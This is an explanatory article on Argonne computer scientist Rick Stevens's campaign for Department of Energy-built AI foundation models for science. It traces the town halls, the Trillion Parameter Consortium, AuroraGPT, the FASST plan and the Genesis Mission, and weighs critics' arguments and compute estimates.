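# Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory and the Case for Government-Built AI for Science

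## Who Rick Stevens is and how he organised support for AI in science

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Since 2019 he has argued that the US Department of Energy (DOE) should build its own very large artificial intelligence (AI) systems for science, energy and national security. He joined Argonne in 1982, according to *Rick Stevens*, the laboratory's official biography of him. He is now its associate laboratory director for Computing, Environment and Life Sciences, and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. In *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), his statement to a US Senate committee, he described more than 30 years of applying computer science to problems from fusion energy to medicine and helping to develop successive generations of supercomputers.

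Argonne is one of 17 national laboratories that DOE funds. The laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and some of them still look after the country's nuclear weapons. Others run particle accelerators, X-ray sources and other large instruments for outside researchers. Together they employ over 50,000 people, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*. They also operate three "exascale" supercomputers, each capable of at least a billion billion arithmetic operations a second: Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, which is at Argonne.

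Stevens wants DOE to build foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The model processes its data in tokens, each often a word or part of a word, though in science a token may also represent a piece of a DNA sequence or a measurement. In his May 2024 slides, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023 but no longer is.

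Several programmes with easily confused names recur in Stevens's career. The latest is the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon). An organisation chart in Department of Energy slides (2026) lists Stevens as its director.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–October 2019 | Four "town hall" meetings on AI for science |
| 2020 | The town hall report; in September, a call from DOE's scientific advisers for a ten-year programme |
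| 2022 | Three more workshops, now with the nuclear weapons side of DOE |
| May 2023 | The second report |
| September 2023 | Stevens's Senate testimony |
| November 2023 | Announcement of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, with Argonne's own model project, AuroraGPT, among its members' efforts |
| May 2024 | Stevens's slides in favour of FASST, a proposed DOE programme to build frontier AI for science |
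| July 2025 | The consortium's first large conference |
| November 2025 | Launch of the Genesis Mission, the national AI-for-science programme that DOE leads |
| 2026 | Stevens at the head of ModCon, the part of the Genesis Mission that builds models; the consortium's second conference |

### The town halls of 2019

Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley hosted the 2019 meetings, which Stevens chaired with Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley. They took the format from the town halls on exascale computing that the laboratories had held in 2007. In *AI for Science Town Halls*, Nichols (2019) said those were followed by more than ten further workshops, the involvement of DOE's advisory committee, and finally the Exascale Computing Initiative, with its machines and its software project. He used this history to explain why everyone was there, and described the new meetings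 as a search for "the next big thing". Stevens (2019) also cited the 2007 town halls as the model in *AI for Science*, a keynote he gave during the series. The organisers openly wanted the process to end in a funded programme.

Each meeting covered roughly the same ground, so that people could attend the nearest one. Participants worked in groups on scientific fields (biology, climate, fusion) and on shared needs such as software, data and hardware. The research association ORAU still hosts the agenda of the last meeting, held in Washington in October, as *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting*. After the group sessions came remarks from DOE headquarters and a panel on AI strategy with officials from DOE, the National Security Agency's research arm, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. This put the people drafting the case for a programme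 in the same room as its likely funders. The three co-chairs then led a session on "killer applications" for AI, and the day finished with a working lunch to coordinate the report.

*AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020) defines "AI for science" very broadly. The term covers machine learning, statistical methods, data analytics, automated control and any other method that builds a model from data and uses it, alone or with simulation, to advance research. The definition does not mention large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

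Sixteen teams of experts each wrote a chapter on one field or technology, covering its current state, its hardest problems and a ten-year roadmap. One idea that recurs across the fields is the "self-driving" laboratory, in which robots carry out experiments and an AI system chooses the next one from the results. Another is using AI to sort data as it leaves an instrument, because new X-ray sources and accelerators produce more than anyone can store or transmit. The chemistry team noted that moving from one important class of battery electrode material to the next had taken 14 years, and thought that machine learning might cut such a step to less than five. The team based this hope on known data, and the co-chairs warned in their summary that AI would "not magically" solve the problems they listed.

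Stevens and his co-chairs also kept their recommendations modest, writing that they were not offering a detailed implementation plan. They suggested working with industry along two roadmaps, one for common AI tools to design and steer instruments and experiments, and the other for continued investment in supercomputers, data and analysis.

The bigger request came from DOE's advisers in September 2020. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Subcommittee on AI/ML, Data-intensive Science and High-Performance Computing* (2020) recommended a ten-year initiative, funded on the scale of the exascale programme, with four closely linked parts: applications, algorithms and basic research, software, and new hardware. The subcommittee also found that commercial AI tools could not meet DOE's needs, since scientific data are often sparse and unlabelled and scientists need to know how uncertain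 a prediction is. An advisory body's recommendation counts for more than one from the town hall organisers, but this one was not fully independent of them. The subcommittee's first meeting included a session with the organisers, and its list of expected benefits follows theirs closely, in places word for word. It also heard from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and from two industrial users of AI, the drug company GSK and General Electric.

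### The second round and its six capabilities

When the laboratories met again in 2022, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, joined DOE's Office of Science in sponsoring and guiding the workshops. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories, joined the original three in leading the work, according to Argonne's announcement on Business Wire, *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*. Stevens was one of six members of the programme committee.

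The organisers also dropped the division by scientific field and grouped the discussion around six things that AI could do. In the resulting report, Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, described them with examples, of which these are a selection:

| Capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Surrogate models: fast AI models that learn from a slow simulation and then stand in for it | A surrogate for a fusion plasma code, over 5,000 times faster than the original |
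| Foundation models for scientific knowledge | Searching the design, production and test records of nuclear weapons for the cause of a component's failure, a job that takes people months |
| Property inference and inverse design | Predicting whether a molecule is toxic from its composition; or, in reverse, finding a molecule that is liquid at room temperature, stores heat well and is not toxic |
| Design, prediction and control of complex systems | Retuning a particle accelerator between experiments, which can take operators hours |
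| AI with robotics for autonomous discovery | Searching combinations of material composition and processing in days or weeks, where it now takes many months |
| Programming and software engineering | Adapting scientific codes to new kinds of computer, so that answers come in weeks and not years |

Of these examples, the fusion surrogate already existed, but the uses of AI for weapons records, the materials search and software were still predictions. Carter and colleagues also cited an existing result from an X-ray source, where machine learning had cut deviations in the beam's orbit tenfold.

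The reason Carter and colleagues gave for regrouping amounts to a change of mind. In 2019, they wrote, it had seemed that scientists across the laboratories could make large gains by adopting AI on their own, field by field. By 2023 they thought this would bring only incremental progress while other countries invested in something bigger. Very large models had emerged in the meantime. Stevens's 2024 slides list the changes of those three years: language models and image generators reached the public, AI began to write computer code, and exascale machines started to arrive. He also saw a trend towards fewer, more universal models.

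That trend is why foundation models got their own chapter. A traditional simulation serves one purpose, and each research team tends to write its own. Carter and colleagues described a move from this one-to-one arrangement to a "1:n" arrangement, in which one trained model serves many tasks. They compared such models to scientific instruments that a whole community builds and shares. The comparison matters politically as well as scientifically, because a model used by chemists, physicists and weapons engineers does not fit into a report with one chapter per field and needs a central budget.

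They recommended a central effort, organised as a series of campaigns, each with hundreds of people from laboratories, universities and companies. Each campaign would gather data from across DOE, fill gaps with data from simulations, and train and test large models for particular fields. They acknowledged that their own profession might lose many entry-level research jobs.

### What the turnout shows

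Stevens told the Senate committee that the seven town halls had drawn over 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies. He used the same figure in his 2024 slides for FASST as evidence of "wide community input".

The attendance figure is uncertain. Stevens, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Science*, slides for a federal working group, counted over 1,000 registrations at the four meetings of 2019. The advisory subcommittee counted over 1,300 people at the same four meetings, and Argonne's press release gave over 1,000 for the 2022 sessions alone. These totals may be compatible, since some people must have come to both rounds and not everyone who registers attends. The count of "more than 30" universities is odder, though technically true, because the 2020 slides already gave more than 90. Despite these discrepancies, well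 over a thousand people took part, and every DOE laboratory sent someone.

Scientists who attended the 2019 meetings, such as a materials scientist who spent two days at Oak Ridge discussing battery data, were not endorsing a plan for DOE to train frontier models, because no such plan existed. According to early slides from the Trillion Parameter Consortium, the group Stevens helped to found next, the first work on trillion-parameter models for science dates to 2020, after those meetings had ended. Attendance in 2022 is better evidence of support for the idea, but the 2022 participants are only part of the count.

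Some participants also stood to gain from the programme, since laboratory staff would run it and receive much of its money, and some of the companies that attended could expect to sell to it. The reports are good evidence on questions such as how many hours an accelerator loses to retuning, because the people who operate it know this better than anyone. They are much weaker evidence that DOE has to build its own large models and cannot buy or adapt someone else's, because few participants had any reason to argue against this.

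### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) extended the effort beyond DOE. When the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility announced the consortium's founding, it said that training a state-of-the-art model with a trillion parameters would occupy an exascale machine for months, so only the largest centres could do it, and that the work called for big teams from many institutions. Stevens said he and his partners had created TPC to speed up work that was already starting at laboratories around the world.

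The early slides set out three aims. The first was to form an open community of researchers who would share methods and tools for building large models for science. The second was to start projects at particular sites and coordinate them "loosely (voluntarily)" to avoid duplicating work. The third was to create a global network for training young researchers. The group did not yet have a website or an executive committee. One of its shared technical problems was how to teach a language model from data that is not language. For genes, the organisers proposed records that begin with names, identifiers and a written description of what the gene does, followed by the DNA and protein sequences. A question in ordinary words would then overlap with the start of the record, and the model could get from there to the sequence. The organisers said the idea still needed testing.

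"The TPC itself is not building a model," Stevens said in September 2024, at a meeting covered in AIwire's *Argonne’s HPC/AI User Forum Wrap Up*. Its name suggests a single giant model, and the same slides begin with the wish to build the world's most powerful foundation models for science, but he said TPC builds a community and incubates projects. He expected members to work rather than watch. The models, including Argonne's AuroraGPT, belong to the members, so TPC's growth is a poor guide to how much model-building is going on.

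The Trillion Parameter Consortium has grown. In *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale*, slides on behalf of the conference organisers, Bernhardt (2026) claimed 2,000 participants from over 100 organisations. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) gave a similar number of organisations but a little over 800 active participants, which is probably the more useful figure. Bernhardt's own list has 89 organisations: 42 in the Americas, 14 in Europe, 15 in Asia and the Pacific, and 18 vendors. It includes 14 of the 17 DOE laboratories, the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and most of Europe's large supercomputing centres. The vendors include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any Chinese institution.

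Stevens opened the first large conference, in July 2025, with a keynote on accelerating science "in the Age of Artificial Super-Intelligence", according to AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025). The second took place in Baltimore from 31 May to 3 June 2026, with 500 people expected and an opening address by Dario Gil, DOE's under secretary for science. Argonne National Laboratory's programme (2026) listed Stevens for three sessions. On the first afternoon he was to moderate a panel on international collaboration, with leaders from DOE, the National Science Foundation and RIKEN, and then give a keynote, "Agentic Science and the DOE Genesis Mission". The next day he had a discussion session on research teams that combine people and AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Much of the rest of the programme was also about agents. Ian Foster, who directs Argonne's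 data science division, called his talk "Scaling from Parameters to Processes".

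## Why Stevens says the government should build its own models

In his Senate testimony of 7 September 2023, Stevens advised researchers to use commercial AI systems "as much as possible" whenever those systems are the best tool and the work is not too sensitive to share. He also wants DOE to build its own models.

People use the phrase "public frontier model" for three different things. A commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is public because anyone can pay to use it, but the company keeps the parameters and can change or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is public because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, though its developer need not reveal the training data. A government-built model is public in the way a national laboratory is, because taxpayers fund it, but most of them will never get to use it if it contains weapons data.

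Stevens likes open-weight models too. In his July 2025 keynote, which AIwire covered, he called Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a milestone. It was the first open model with a trillion parameters, a size he and his partners in the Trillion Parameter Consortium had once imagined for open science models. He also praised AM-Thinking-v1, a much smaller reasoning model that ran on his laptop. He took these models as a sign that science could have its own at the same scale, not as a reason to stop building them.

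Kimi K2's Chinese origin matters to Stevens's case. After a February 2026 meeting on the Genesis Mission, Duraisamy (2026) wrote in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* that all the top open-weight models now came from China. He thought that if American science depended on closed models instead, reproducing and validating results would become "structurally impossible". That is too strong, since other scientists can check many results without the model that produced them, but Stevens wants the government to fill the gap Duraisamy describes.

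### The argument he gave the Senate

Stevens raised the obvious objection himself, asking why DOE could not just use GPT-4. His case for a government programme comes down to four claims:

- AI will transform science.
- The country that leads in AI will lead in science and security.
- Commercial models fall short on specialised data, on trust and on security.
- Only DOE has the data, the machines and the staff to do better.

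On the first of these, Stevens thought it "quite possible" that powerful AI could bring a century's worth of progress in ten years. His evidence was that AI had already made some calculations, in weather prediction and molecular structure, at least 100 times faster. But a calculation is only part of a research project. If it takes half of the project's time, making it 100 times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up about 91% of the work a hundredfold. Stevens answers that AI will also plan and run the experiments, in robotic "science factories". The Department of Energy has a smaller goal. *ModCon* (2026), its set of slides on the Genesis Mission's model consortium, gives the aim as doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. Even if Stevens is right about the speed, commercial models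 could provide it.

The claim about leadership has a similar weakness. Stevens pointed to estimates that China's government was spending $2–9 billion a year on AI, and to Falcon, a strong model from Abu Dhabi, but the United States can lead in AI without DOE leading in anything. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who had left a DOE laboratory, made this point in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024), his response to DOE's request for comments on its proposed AI programme. He wrote that private industry alone was paying for the race to build human-level AI. He gave the example of the Nvidia circuits that now do much of the world's AI arithmetic. They first appeared in DOE's Summit supercomputer in 2018, but the press release for its launch did not mention them.

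Lockwood was then a principal engineer at Microsoft, where he supported the company's largest AI supercomputers, according to his biography at USENIX, a computing association. He stressed that his opinions were his own, but Microsoft is one of the companies DOE would rely on if it took his advice. The best reply to him is that companies choose what to lead in, and no American company has to give scientists a model they can inspect or make fusion reactors a priority.

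**Specialised data.** Stevens said that DOE held thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had been trained on, and that commercial systems would never be trained deeply on it. Lockwood answered that a language model adapted to one field does worse than a larger general one. This is a serious objection to a chemistry chatbot, but it has less force for measurements and simulation output, which are not language and are mostly absent from general models' training data. Lockwood partly agreed, calling scientific data DOE's strongest asset for small models of particular fields. He suggested distillation, in which a large commercial model generates good training examples for a small one, so DOE would need access to a frontier model but would not have to train one.

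He also complained that DOE's experts talked of trillion-parameter models for science but cited successes with models of a few billion parameters that take a couple of hours to train. He wrote that DOE should say which kind it wanted, because the two have little in common.

One of Stevens's reasons is trust. In a May 2024 talk, covered in AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024), he showed a program that GPT-4 had written to solve equations for how charge moves through a semiconductor. The program ran and gave answers, and Stevens asked who could check them. His question is a good one, but it applies equally to a program written by a government model.

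His demand for known training data is harder to answer. Only someone who knows what a model was trained on can tell whether it worked out the answer to a test question or had already seen it. Companies can also shut down their commercial models. OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025 and shut it down in July, as Lockwood (2026) notes while making a different point in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. Anyone who had built a study on that model could no longer rerun the work. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model, but that doesn't reveal its training data.

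**Security.** Stevens wants the most powerful models inside secure sites, where cleared staff can develop, use and test them. But DOE can run other people's models on its own machines, and Argonne already does. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes a private service at the laboratory with about 30 models, most of them open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. That may be enough for sensitive work in general. Classified data cannot go to a company's ordinary training staff, so someone with clearance would have to adapt the model on site. DOE therefore needs people who know how to train models, which is a much smaller requirement than training a frontier model from scratch.

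Lockwood most strongly criticized Stevens's last claim, that DOE is uniquely placed to do the work. He estimated that training Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, would have occupied all of DOE's Frontier supercomputer for at least three to six months, with no other science running. A trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long.

Lockwood was more worried about staff. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) attacks a Vanderbilt University policy paper that wanted the government to build everything from chips to applications. "You can't go down to the local Walmart and just buy AI expertise," Lockwood wrote. Government pays less and makes decisions by consensus, and its work can stop when Congress fails to pass a budget. Some of these objections do not apply to the national laboratories, whose staff are mostly contractor employees, not civil servants,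 and Lockwood himself praised DOE's record of working with industry. Still, Stevens had told the Senate that leading AI groups put about 1,000 researchers and developers on a small number of models, and few of DOE's many scientists have done that kind of work.

DOE's own advisers no longer suggest that the department can manage alone. In July 2026, the SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee (2026) told it that "public investment alone is insufficient".

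### AuroraGPT

Lockwood ended one of his complaints with a challenge. He would love to see a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, he wrote, and not just for a few steps followed by a paper. AuroraGPT, the project that Stevens leads with Ian Foster, is the closest that Argonne has come to trying. It is a pilot, which Argonne pays for from its internal research fund, so it cannot show what a large national programme would achieve. The work has five main stages:

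1. **Data.** The team collects general text, scientific papers and databases, converts them to plain text and removes duplicates. Database records need rewriting as prose. Filling in a template thousands of times produces so much repetition that a model memorises it, so the team has another language model write the descriptions, with instructions to stick to the facts in the record and use every field.
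2. **Pre-training.** The model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection.
3. **Post-training.** Example conversations and human preferences turn the raw predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.
4. **Evaluation.** The team combines multiple-choice questions, open problems such as writing scientific code, complete research tasks with a scientist, and observation of everyday use.
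5. **Deployment.** Researchers use the finished versions through Argonne's private service.

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's project page, *AuroraGPT*, lists planned models ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters "or more". When the Aurora supercomputer first entered the Top500 ranking, Afifi-Sabet reported in TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* that training of a trillion-parameter model had just begun. He wrote that the work was limited to 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, and that the tests were using only 64.

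The models Argonne trained were far smaller. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), a December 2025 slide deck by one of the leaders of the training team, reports a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens using 64 nodes, and one with 2 billion parameters that had reached 7 trillion tokens on up to 520 nodes. The larger model has less than a hundredth of the trillion parameters in the headlines. The team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3, changing the sizes of the inner layers to suit Aurora's processors, according to a case study also called *AuroraGPT* (ALCF).

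Much of the effort went into getting the machine to do the job at all. The obstacles Foreman listed were new hardware, AI software that did not properly support it, and a file system that other users could slow down. To mix many sources in fixed proportions, for example, the software needs an index of where each batch of tokens sits in the files. Building the index for 2 trillion tokens took about an hour because the original program ran on a single device. The team cut this to two minutes by spreading the work over many devices. Argonne now has people who can do this kind of engineering, which answers part of Lockwood's point about staff.

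The scientific return is less clear. Foreman and ALCF present curves of training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A smooth fall in loss shows that training went well, but not that the model helps a chemist. Thakur's slides discuss test results, but for other models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on a test of 4,425 astronomy questions, which he judged nearly saturated.

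AuroraGPT could have settled the argument about data. Thakur listed among its intended outcomes a measurement of how much a model gains when scientific papers and datasets are added to the usual web text, but his slides give no result. His partial list of the training material includes about 13 terabytes of general web text and 9 gigabytes of code from DOE. Most of the remaining scientific material comes from public collections of papers and public databases of molecules and proteins, which companies can also get. The vast private store of measurements that Stevens described to the Senate had barely entered the project.

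The weather model AERIS is better evidence for government-built models. Argonne researchers trained it on Aurora in versions of up to 80 billion parameters. Foreman reported that its medium-range forecasts beat those of a leading conventional system and were competitive with those of GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. This suggests DOE can build an excellent specialised model, though AERIS used no private data and was trained on ERA5, a public European record of past weather.

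By May 2026 AuroraGPT was no longer at the centre of Stevens's work. Department of Energy slides on ModCon, the Genesis Mission consortium he directs, do not list AuroraGPT among the 16 model teams. But several of AuroraGPT's leaders hold posts at ModCon. Foster, for instance, runs the work on AI agents, and Sandeep Madireddy, who helped lead AuroraGPT's evaluation, runs the work on models that combine text with other kinds of data.

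### From one large model to a platform

The 16 teams are a change of direction. In May 2024 Stevens wanted one broad model for each of six kinds of scientific work, and told his audience "not many models, not tiny models". Two years later his consortium had separate teams for the power grid, fusion, particle accelerators, critical minerals and a dozen other subjects. He still wants large models, although companies increasingly supply the general reasoning. The notice for his February talk, *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), promised foundation models trained on scientific data "at an unprecedented scale".

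The laboratories had begun testing that arrangement a year earlier. On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories spent a day trying the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own research problems at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. OpenAI staff attended. By Thakur's count, the scientists assessed more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 responses. OpenAI's o3-mini-high derived a new equation for a model of interacting spins for a Brookhaven researcher, who went on working with the system despite "quite a few errors" in its answers.

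Thakur presented the Jam as part of AuroraGPT's evaluation and as a source of conversations for its post-training. He said it was also meant to help the companies improve their models. An expert's judgement of where a model goes wrong in nuclear physics is scarce and valuable data. It was one of the things DOE had that companies lacked, and the laboratories shared it.

Stevens's favourite example that summer was also a commercial tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches and writes reports. In a talk covered in BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025), he said he gave it a single image from a colleague's slide, showing a table of complex chemical structures, and had an 18-page review article ten minutes later. The speed and length are impressive, but they don't show that the review was correct. Stevens had the same worry about GPT-4's program a year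 earlier.

In the same talk he described a "scientific AI platform" in which large reasoning models, running locally or in the cloud, would sit on top of simulation codes, automated laboratories, organised stores of knowledge and specialised models for particular fields. *Agentic AI & Science* (Foster, 2026) showed how these parts might work together in a search for peptides, short protein-like molecules, that kill bacteria without harming human cells. There are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible peptides 20 building blocks long, far too many to test. One agent retrieves papers on a peptide and asks ChatGPT which organism it might act on. Other agents predict the molecule's structure, discard poor candidates, run simulations on a supercomputer and send the remaining candidates to a robotic laboratory. The results then guide the next round. ChatGPT supplies the general reasoning, and nearly everything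 else is work that national laboratories do well.

The Genesis Mission has adopted much of this design. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes the mission's models programme as combining "frontier industry capability with DOE-specific expertise". Duraisamy reports that Stevens told him privately that Genesis should be "Openclaw for Science", a reference to a popular program for running AI agents.

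Stevens has tried this himself with agents that attempt to reproduce papers from DOE laboratories, which he described in *Building the Future of AI* (Stevens, 2026), a talk to an OpenAI audience. The agents run on OpenClaw, controlled by OpenAI's GPT or a competitor's model. An agent reads the paper, plans the work, finds or writes the code, runs it on anything from Stevens's home computers to Aurora, and compares the results with the published figures. Over about 200 papers, the agents averaged about 7.5 out of 10 for how much of a paper they covered and 8 for how well the results agreed. Other agents wrote the marking scheme and applied it, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

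One case is more convincing than the averages. An agent could not reproduce a result in a paper only a few days old, so Stevens told it to look for a mistake in the paper. After about a hundred attempts, it found one that, when repeated, gave exactly the published figures.

This experiment is awkward for the claim that science needs a government-trained model, because general commercial models were doing DOE's own research tasks from start to finish. According to Stevens, they almost always succeeded when the code was open, the data were public and the job could run on a workstation. They tended to fail when the code was proprietary, the paper was paywalled or the computation was huge. Training a model on more physics would not remove those obstacles, but DOE could remove many of them. Stevens also complained that more than half of the laboratories' work never reaches the open literature.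 If DOE published it, as he wants, both his agents and every company that trains models would benefit.

General commercial models also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Those results make it harder to argue that advanced reasoning needs a special scientific model, but they are weak evidence about the value of DOE's data, because mathematics needs no measurements. They do not affect the case for government-built models in classified work, because a weapons laboratory has to control where any model runs and who sees the data.

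Stevens's demand for known training data is also still justified, as his own experiment shows. A commercial model may have been trained on many of the papers that his agents reproduced, along with later work that explains or corrects them. This is unlikely for the paper that was a few days old, but to rule it out for the others, he would need to know what the model was trained on.

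## How much computing power Stevens asks for, and what was built

Stevens measures the computing power DOE needs in AI exaflops. One AI exaflop is a billion billion operations a second at the low precision AI developers use, usually 16 bits per number or fewer. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit numbers, which take much more work to process. Aurora reaches about one exaflop on the ranking's test, but more than 20 with 16-bit numbers.

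### What one model costs

On his May 2024 slides, Stevens estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. In a later talk, Stevens added a term for the comparisons the model makes between tokens, but this usually makes little difference to the total in a very large model.

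Take a model with a trillion parameters and the 15 trillion training tokens that he gives for GPT-4. It needs

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 15 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The figure for Aurora's speed comes from another of his slides, which Foster used in a talk on AuroraGPT. Aurora's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, contain 127,488 "tiles". Each tile can do about 180 trillion operations a second (180 teraflops), for a total of 22.9 AI exaflops. Stevens assumed that a real training run would get about 40% of this, or 9.2 exaflops. At that speed, the run would take about 9.8 million seconds, or 113 days, on the whole machine with no breakdowns. On 520 nodes, the most that Foreman reported for AuroraGPT, it would take more than six years.

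Stevens wanted DOE to train about ten frontier models a year. At 113 days each on Aurora, they would occupy three such machines all year, leaving no time for the climate scientists and engineers who use them for simulation. He therefore asked for separate AI machines, "to avoid cannibalizing" the general ones.

### The FASST plan

FASST was the programme that would pay for them. Stevens presented these yearly targets on 29 May 2024:

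| Fiscal year | AI exaflops | Foundation models | Applications | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 100 | 6 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 200 | 8 | 30 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 500 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 12 | 60 | 20,000 |

He also wanted 2,000 staff, and 1,000 trillion tokens of training data over five years, about 67 times the figure he gave for GPT-4. The computing and data targets are reasonably consistent. Stevens did not specify the size of the models, but if each has a trillion parameters, training on 1,000 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, whether one model trains on all of them or 12 models each train on a twelfth. Aurora would need more than 20 years for that, and the machines planned for 2030 would need about six months.

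The data were the weaker part of the plan. Stevens warned that if the tokens did not arrive on schedule, data preparation would set the pace of the whole programme. DOE has hundreds of petabytes of scientific data, but someone has to clean, describe and convert detector readings and simulation files into tokens before they can be used for training. Stevens called this work "labor and inference intensive", meaning that it takes both human work and heavy use of existing AI models. On average, DOE would have to produce a dataset the size of GPT-4's every four weeks. He expected only 100 trillion tokens in the "first few years", which leaves 900 trillion for the rest of the five years.

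His breakdown by field also inspires little confidence. Accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors each get exactly 100 trillion tokens, which looks more like an allocation than a count of existing data. Mathematics gets 42 trillion, far more than mathematicians have ever written, so AI systems would have to generate nearly all of it.

Stevens's warning has proved more accurate than his schedule. Genesis Mission director Dario Gil told Wilkinson (2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*) that preparing DOE's datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

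### From FASST to Genesis

The laboratories began preparing Congress a year before Stevens presented his targets. In 2023 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that DOE staff were using the second town hall report in congressional briefings, including one for the whole Senate. AIP described the proposed initiative as partly a follow-on to the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which was about to end.

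In May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer called for $32 billion a year for AI research across all non-defence agencies. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski then introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which Stevens summarised as $12 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year on average. The bill would only have authorised the spending, and Congress would have had to vote the money separately. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

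The Genesis Mission revived much of the plan ten months later, with far less money for models. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), DOE announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects in December 2025, including $30 million to Argonne for ModCon. That $30 million is about an eightieth of what the bill would have allowed FASST in an average year, though FASST would also have paid for computers, data and applications.

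ModCon's task is broad for $30 million in funding. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* describes the task as building and deploying "self-improving AI models" with DOE's data, facilities and expertise. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* also lists shared tools for the other teams, including data pipelines, quality and safety tests, and software for running many AI agents. Oak Ridge leads a companion project, the American Science Cloud, which connects the laboratories' computers, instruments and datasets so scientists can use them together.

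The headline figures for Genesis are much larger. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and companies have promised another $2.5 billion. But the companies are contributing things like computing time and access to their models, and DOE can't direct much of the agencies' share.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft from November 2026 would give Genesis work at three DOE offices up to about $468 million, a fifth of the yearly average in the FASST bill. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. He told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission also needed a bipartisan law if it was to last.

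Congress has provided so little new money that scientists have reason to ask what the agencies are giving up to find $5 billion. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 million bet to supercharge science faces spending headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio and could not replace the work of other agencies. Even if Gil is right about his own office, cuts to ordinary research are a serious problem for Stevens's case because they reduce the supply of new measurements that AI for science needs to learn from.

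### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Stevens compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in 2023 and again in 2026, in the GovCIO Media & Research interview *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. He was talking about urgency, and cited global competition and the speed of progress in AI.

The Manhattan Project was far larger than FASST would have been. It cost about $2 billion at the time, well over $30 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. FASST would have had $12 billion and 2,000 staff. The gap in staff is smaller than it looks, because most of the wartime workers built and ran factories. A better comparison is the development team of Meta's Llama 3, whose 327 members are listed in Stevens's own slides. His 2,000 staff would come to about 167 for each of 12 models, half of Meta's number, and many of them would be preparing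 data or building applications.

The goals differ even more. The wartime scientists would know whether their bomb worked. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, an interview with Gil, notes that Genesis has no such single yes-or-no goal. Gil answered that success would mean 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. AlphaFold is the Google DeepMind system that learned from about 200,000 known protein structures and predicted 200 million more. Gil's target at least has a number and a date, though people will disagree about what counts as comparable.

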